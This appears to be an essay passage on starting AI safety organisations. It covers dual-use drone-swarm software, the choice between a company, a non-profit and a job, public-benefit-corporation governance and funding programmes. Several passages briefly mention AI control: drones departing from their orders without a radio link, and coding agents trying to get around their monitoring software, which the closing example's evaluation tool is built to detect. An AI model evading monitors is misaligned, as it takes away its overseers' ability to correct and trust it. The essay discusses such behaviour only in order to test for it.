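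Someone else would probably have entered this market. The AI security company Lakera says it is working on voice systems too. Forum Ventures, a start-up investor, had the idea and the money for a company that would make voice AI more reliable and secure, starting with healthcare and banking, and advertised for a chief executive to found it.

### Mutable Tactics and the limits of defence

Mutable Tactics makes software that lets one person direct several drones. Its founders are Colin MacLeod, a former British Army officer who served in Iraq and Afghanistan, and Enrique Muñoz de Cote, a robotics specialist. In *Mutable Tactics closes pre-seed funding round*, written on behalf of the lead investor, Seraphim Space, Martin (2026) explains that a commander sets a goal and limits, the software turns them into actions for each drone, and the drones keep coordinating even if they lose GPS or their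 radio link. The company raised $2.1 million in March 2026, partly from the National Security Strategic Investment Fund, and is developing the software with two European governments.

The word "defence" is ambiguous here because armed forces use it for everything they do. Some of Mutable Tactics' work is protective in the ordinary sense. EF reports that the company beat 75 teams, including large military contractors, in a Danish-Ukrainian competition to counter drones. Nothing known about the other three companies comes as close to an outside test of whether the product works. But Entrepreneur First's *Mutable Tactics* also lists surveillance and reconnaissance as uses, which help an army attack as well as defend. The company's own description, reproduced in Founder Lodge's *Mutable Tactics* (2026), lists "Increased Combat Effectiveness" before keeping soldiers out of exposed positions.

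An aggressor could probably use the software just as well as a defender, since drones that can arrange themselves to intercept an attack can also arrange themselves to carry one out. Nothing in the product's design prevents this, though export law and the company's choice of customers may keep it away from aggressors. By saving soldiers' lives, the software may also make a government more willing to start a fight, which is similar to an old objection to missile shields.

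The founders base their case on a different danger, that machines will act outside their orders. MacLeod argues that armies now have more drones than people to fly them, so human attention has become the constraint. Muñoz de Cote says the software combines machine learning with more predictable methods, so that its behaviour stays explainable and people keep "meaningful human control". According to Martin, officers can step in whenever they need to. But the product's main attraction is that it works without a radio link, and nobody can step in while the link is down. Control then depends on whether the limits the officer set beforehand cover what the drones encounter. An army could test this by cutting the link during exercises and counting how often the drones depart from their instructions.

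Governments pay for the software, and if it does help to repel an invasion, it protects everyone in the country. If it were used in an offensive, the people on the other side would be worse off. The company won a contest with more than 75 entrants, so plenty of others are probably working on the problem, although the win is some evidence that their versions would have been worse.

Def/acc could include a company like this, since Clifford wrote in his announcement that it "isn't (just) about technology for the military". But if a defence should not make its owner freer to attack, only a version of the software restricted to intercepting drones could reasonably be called a defence.

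## Choosing between a company, a non-profit and a job

Limiting a product to defence usually means turning away some customers, which investors rarely welcome. This is partly why people who work on AI risk disagree about whether to start companies or leave the work to charities, governments and AI developers' safety teams.

Prince and Josh, who organised EF's 2025 hackathon, argue for companies with the formula impact = magnitude × direction. Magnitude is how much an organisation changes the world, and direction is whether the change makes the world safer. They think people in AI safety worry about direction and neglect magnitude, which start-ups are unusually good at producing. They admit that "it is tough" for a growing company to keep its direction, but are encouraged by the safety start-ups and specialist funders that already exist.

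Under the formula, growth multiplies the harm if direction turns negative. Suppose a small non-profit has a magnitude of 1 and a direction of +1, giving an impact of 1. A company has a magnitude of 10 and a direction of +0.5 if it keeps to its purpose or −0.5 if it doesn't. On average, the company does more good than the non-profit only if its chance of keeping to its purpose is above 60 per cent. Even if the company were ten times bigger, that chance would have to be above 51 per cent.

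The result changes if a company that loses its purpose becomes useless rather than harmful, with a direction of zero. The company with a magnitude of 10 then needs only a 20 per cent chance of staying on course, and the bigger one needs 2 per cent. So a lot depends on what happens to safety companies that lose their purpose. A firm that drifts into compliance software, as HelmGuard may have done, does little harm, but one that starts making AI more powerful could do a lot.

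### The case for a company

Companies can raise far more money than charities. *AI safety needs startups* (Mawby and Landes, 2026) puts 2025 venture investment in AI at about $190 billion. Investors put $180 million into a single round for Flapping Airplanes, a new AI laboratory, which is about as much as some of the biggest funders of AI safety spend on grants annually. Flapping Airplanes isn't a safety company, so its round is weak evidence of what investors would pay for safety, and Mawby and Landes accept that safety products can be hard to sell. But charities depend on a few donors, whose funding can stop suddenly. The FTX Future Fund had granted roughly $32 million to AI safety projects in six months when it collapsed in 2022, according to *Why AI safety should be for profit* (2026).

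Founders also learn from revenue whether anyone wants what they make. Mawby and Landes argue that a research group can survive for years by persuading grantmakers, without proving its value to the people who would use its work. Feedback from sales is therefore an advantage of starting a company, though it shows only that a product helps its buyers.

A product can also reach people who would never read a safety paper, because a manager can buy a monitoring tool without believing in AI catastrophe. Mawby and Landes compare AI with card payments, which pass through a shop terminal, a processor, a card network and a bank, any of which can check for fraud. A request to an AI model similarly passes through filters and monitoring software that outside firms can supply. Once such tools are on sale, governments can require companies to use them. That is probably the best argument for safety companies,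 since a legal requirement can create demand for protection that companies would not otherwise buy.

The last argument concerns jobs. Kidd (2025), in *AI safety undervalues founders*, wants the field to grow 10- to 100-fold in eight years. He helps run MATS, a programme that trains AI safety researchers, and reports that the number of researchers it places is growing by only 25% a year, which comes to sixfold over eight years. *Entrepreneur-in-Residence* (2026), a job notice from the AI governance research organisation GovAI, mentions nearly 20,000 applications a year for a fellowship with just over 100 places.

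Kidd's argument is a stronger case for founding an organisation than for making it for-profit, as most of the successful founders he lists run non-profits. It drew a long critical reply, apparently from Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong. The critic also wants more organisations, but says that large existing ones, such as Anthropic and Google DeepMind, could take on plenty of people. He doubts that adding people helps in itself, because a bigger field attracts people who want its money and status and learn to pass its selection processes. Kidd answers that MATS has become more selective, accepting 4.3 per cent of applicants in summer 2025, down from 33 per cent in 2022. The critic points out that one would also expect the rate to fall if more people were trying to game the selection.

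### The case against, and the replies

Customers pay to reduce their own losses. *Why AI safety should be for profit* quotes Kat Woods, who says that for-profits "massively distort your incentives" because buyers want their own lives to improve immediately. The article replies that the law can make harm to the public a cost to the company. For example, xAI restricted its Grok image generator after California's attorney general began investigating sexualised images of real people, and Character.AI announced new safety features only after bereaved families sued.

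Legal pressure clearly prompted both companies to act, but only after identifiable people had been hurt. It would do less to prevent a catastrophe whose damages no company could pay. Ralston, who invests in safety start-ups, argues in *How profits can drive AI safety* that safety must become profitable to spread, as it did in aviation and cybersecurity. But he too expects that profit alone won't deal with threats such as misaligned AI and permanent authoritarian surveillance, and he calls for public investment and international cooperation.

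Critics say investors' demand for growth pulls safety companies away from their safety goals. Their main examples are OpenAI, which lost roughly half its safety researchers in 2024, and Anthropic. In 2022 Anthropic's founders said it should not build bigger models than its rivals or stoke excitement about them. *EA as a Moloch nobody chose* points out that by February 2026 it was a frontier company worth $380 billion. Mawby and Landes agree that Anthropic is now speeding up AI, but credit it with using its position to argue for limits on autonomous weapons and mass surveillance. They know of too few other cases to call this drift a pattern.

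That is fair, since a firm selling monitoring software doesn't need the vast sums that training frontier models requires. Their other reply, that research charities also drift towards whatever pleases conference reviewers and grantmakers, is weaker, because they describe the failures of non-profits as "mostly benign", meaning wasted time. Wasted time has a direction of zero in the formula, while the critics' complaint is that a company's direction can be negative.

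Safety products may also speed up AI development. One commenter on Mawby and Landes's article expects AI developers to treat each new alignment technique as permission to race harder. The reply was that developers race for money and national security, and would do so anyway. Kidd's critic predicts that young founders will end up selling AI developers "vaguely safety-adjacent" reinforcement learning environments, which are practice tasks that a model learns from by trial and error. Kidd knew of only two such companies that had come out of AI safety, compared with about 150 organisations that promote it. The critic offered to bet that there would be many more such companies within a year or two.

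Since then, GovAI has cited Trajectory Labs, which builds safety evaluations and training environments for frontier developers, as an example of a company founded by its alumni. One company is not enough to show whether the bet was right, and its effect depends on whether its environments train models to accept correction, for example, or to write code faster.

Even if a safety product doesn't improve any model, it can do harm by giving false assurance. In September 2026 Apollo Research, which tests AI models for dangerous behaviour, argued that testing only the finished model could not have caught the problems behind some recent incidents, because they arose much earlier in development. Apollo has an interest in this argument because its evaluators would benefit from deeper access. Still, a developer could truthfully advertise that its model had passed a test that could not have found the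 problem.

The remaining objection is that ordinary investors would fund the profitable ideas anyway. Kidd himself lists six AI security start-ups that raised venture money in 2025. Mawby and Landes respond that markets leave gaps unfilled for years. Their example is online payments, which existed in the 1990s but which nobody made easy for programmers until Stripe, founded in 2010. They add that having a safety product six months sooner could matter a great deal if powerful AI is close. But they chose Stripe with hindsight, and AI security already has many well-funded competitors.

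Specialist backers probably add more where a product has no obvious market yet. TamperSec is developing a box that fits around AI servers, detects tampering at the scale of nanometres and deletes a secret key if it finds any. Governments could use it to check compliance with a treaty on AI, but no such treaty exists. In a profile published by Catalyze Impact, which helps people start AI safety organisations, TamperSec lists EF's def/acc as a supporter, alongside a grantmaker and Catalyze itself, but does not say whether EF bought shares. The listing is stronger evidence of a link to the programme than the dates and products that connect HelmGuard and Parakeet to it.

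### What can hold a company to its purpose

Marius Hobbhahn has warned that founders find it "very easy to rationalize" each commercial decision as they make it. He nonetheless decided that Apollo Research, the evaluation organisation he leads, should become a company. It explained in January that demand for its work was growing and would be hard to meet at scale as a non-profit (Apollo Research, 2026). It became a public benefit corporation (PBC), like Anthropic and OpenAI's for-profit arm.

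Directors of a Delaware PBC must balance shareholders' financial interests, the interests of the people the company affects, and a public benefit named in its charter. The law leaves that balance almost entirely to the directors. ITPro's *OpenAI is shifting to a for-profit corporate structure* notes that the PBC form doesn't force them to take any particular action. *Aligned Structuring of AI Startups* (Weiss, 2026) explains that a court will accept any informed and disinterested decision that a person of sound judgement could approve. Only shareholders with a large enough stake can sue over the mission, and nobody has reported such a suit in Delaware.

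PBC status therefore allows directors to put safety first but does not require them to. Weiss thinks they mostly could already. Directors of an ordinary corporation can spend money on safety if they can plausibly say it serves shareholders in the long run, and start-up investors rarely sue founders, because a reputation for suing would lose them future deals.

State attorneys general can act when a charity strays from its purpose, but no official has that role for a company that starts as a public benefit corporation (PBC). In April 2025, critics of OpenAI's restructuring, including three Nobel laureates, appealed to the attorneys general of Delaware and California. The attorneys general won concessions, including that the mission takes precedence over profit on safety and security issues.

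Founders can also keep control by holding shares with extra votes. Luthien, which makes software for controlling AI agents, gives its two founders shares that carry seven votes each. If all other shares carry one vote, the founders can outvote everyone else as long as together they own more than an eighth of the company. This protects the mission from investors, but not from founders changing their minds, which is the danger Hobbhahn described.

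Independent directors are meant to guard against that. Apollo Research reserves the third and sixth seats on its board for "mission directors", who may put the mission above other considerations. It gave the first of these seats to Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the *AI 2027* scenario. The board has three seats, so the other two directors can still outvote him unless he has a veto. Luthien's charter provides for a similar director, but the company has put off appointing one and has set no deadline.

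The choice of investors matters most early on. Apollo raised its seed round from funds, including Ralston's, that it says understand and support its mission. Such funds offer less protection once a company needs more money than they can provide, because whoever supplies the next round can set conditions. Weiss argues that suppliers of computing power can do the same, since even directors who care only about the public may give way if the company would otherwise fail.

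Capping investors' profits can backfire. Weiss imagines an investor whose stake is worth about $50 million, considering a plan that would change its value to either $60 million or $45 million. With a $50 million cap on the payout, the investor could lose $5 million but gain nothing. Plans that cost money now and might pay off later therefore become less attractive, even if their purpose is safety. A $5 million cap would make the investor indifferent to the plan's outcome, and a $500 million cap would have no effect.

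More specific promises are easier to enforce, because a breach is far easier to prove than a failure to balance interests well. Start-up charters routinely give investors a veto over decisions such as paying dividends. A founder could similarly give an independent body a veto over selling the company to an AI developer, for example. Weiss notes some uncertainty about how far Delaware law lets a charter take decisions away from the board, so a founder would need a lawyer to draft the clause.

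### Routes other than EF

An organisation's legal form sometimes depends on the funding available. Luthien was a non-profit when it went through Catalyze's programme in the winter of 2024–25. It became a public benefit corporation a year later, partly because grants came slowly and partly because its next programme, Seldon Lab, accepts only for-profit companies. Of the eleven organisations in that Catalyze cohort, at least seven were non-profits or leaning towards becoming one, and three were companies.

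Seldon Lab is an accelerator for AI security start-ups. It invests up to $500,000 in each, according to Effective Altruism Opportunities Board's *Request For Startups, AI Security*. Six teams presented at its second demo day in April 2026. Seldon lists drift away from safety among the ways it could fail. Its first companies had raised more than $10 million in total when Charbel-Raphaël Segerie asked what difference Seldon had made to them. Co-founder Esben Kran credited it with at least $565,000 of direct investment and with blocking a predatory investor. He also said that Workshop Labs, one of the companies, had independently attributed its successful funding round to Seldon.

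Catalyze Impact had participants test possible cofounders online for two months before the chosen pairs worked together in London. It also runs two funding networks, one of donors and one of investors. GovAI instead employs a founder for a year, paying £70,000 to £113,500 in London or $80,000 to $180,000 in Washington. It accepts a deliberate decision not to launch as a legitimate result.

BlueDot Impact's *Incubator Week* lets two potential cofounders try working together for five days without leaving their jobs. BlueDot is less in favour of companies than Landes is in his article, although he works there. It thinks a non-profit is often the best fit, and that the incentives for impact and growth align well only in "rare cases".

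| Route | Money | Equity taken | Legal form | Stage and timing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seldon Lab | Up to $500,000 | Yes | Company only | Early teams; latest batch January to April 2026 |
| Catalyze Impact (2024–25 terms) | Stipend on request, introductions to funders | None announced | Either | People seeking a cofounder |
| GovAI | A year's salary and about $150,000 in seed funding | None | Either | Idea stage; rolling applications |
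| BlueDot Incubator Week | Up to $200,000 in grants | None | Either | Pairs of possible cofounders; next date not yet announced |
| BlueDot Seed Grants | $20,000 to $200,000 | None | New projects or organisations | Any time; decision in about four weeks |

Grants let founders raise money without giving up equity. At EF's price of $125,000 for 8 per cent, raising GovAI's $150,000 would mean giving up 9.6 per cent of the company. Lists of such programmes go out of date quickly, and Kidd's list, from November 2025, still recommended applying to def/acc.

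### A researcher with an evaluation tool

Suppose a researcher has built a tool that tests whether AI coding agents try to get around the software monitoring them. She could start a company to sell it, give it away through a non-profit, or work on it as an employee of an AI laboratory or a government body such as the UK's AI Security Institute (formerly the AI Safety Institute). She expects to need two engineers, and employing the three of them would cost $600,000 a year.

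She would first need to find out who would use the results. Businesses that run coding agents bear much of the damage when an agent misbehaves, so they have a reason to want an honest test. At $50,000 a year each, twelve such customers would cover her costs. If several agree to paid trials, a company is a sensible choice. She could still publish her method so that people who never buy the tool also benefit.

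The researcher should lean towards a non-profit if her main users would be AI developers wanting to show the public that a new model is safe. A developer that pays for a verdict can switch to another evaluator after a bad one. Barnes, the founder of METR, a non-profit that assesses developers' safety claims, explains in *ElizabethBarnes's quick takes* that METR has not accepted payment from frontier laboratories for running evaluations. That independence is expensive because METR competes with the same laboratories for staff. BlueDot's largest seed grant would pay for her team for only four months, so she would need a long-term donor before hiring anyone.

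A job is the better option if the tool works only with access to a model during training. A laboratory can give her that access immediately, whereas an outside company would have to negotiate for it. But her employer would probably own what she builds and decide what she may publish. Before signing, she should ask about both, and whether a test like hers has ever delayed a release. A government institute suits her better if she wants several developers to face the same test, provided it can get the access she needs.

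Competition could change the answer even if customers are keen. Apollo Research already sells Watcher, a tool that monitors coding agents. If her tool catches the same behaviour, a new company might make that protection available a few months sooner at most, and she would probably do more good by joining Apollo or releasing her tests for anyone to use. The case for a company is much stronger if her tool catches things that Watcher misses.

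If she remains unsure, she should start with the option that is easiest to reverse. A non-profit can become a company later, but the change costs money. Apollo had an outside firm value the intellectual property it wanted to transfer, then paid the non-profit that amount. It had also been telling its funders since 2023 that it might make the change. Turning a company into a non-profit is harder, because investors expect a return. A year at GovAI would let her approach customers and donors before choosing a legal form, as long as she can do the work without access to a laboratory's unreleased models.
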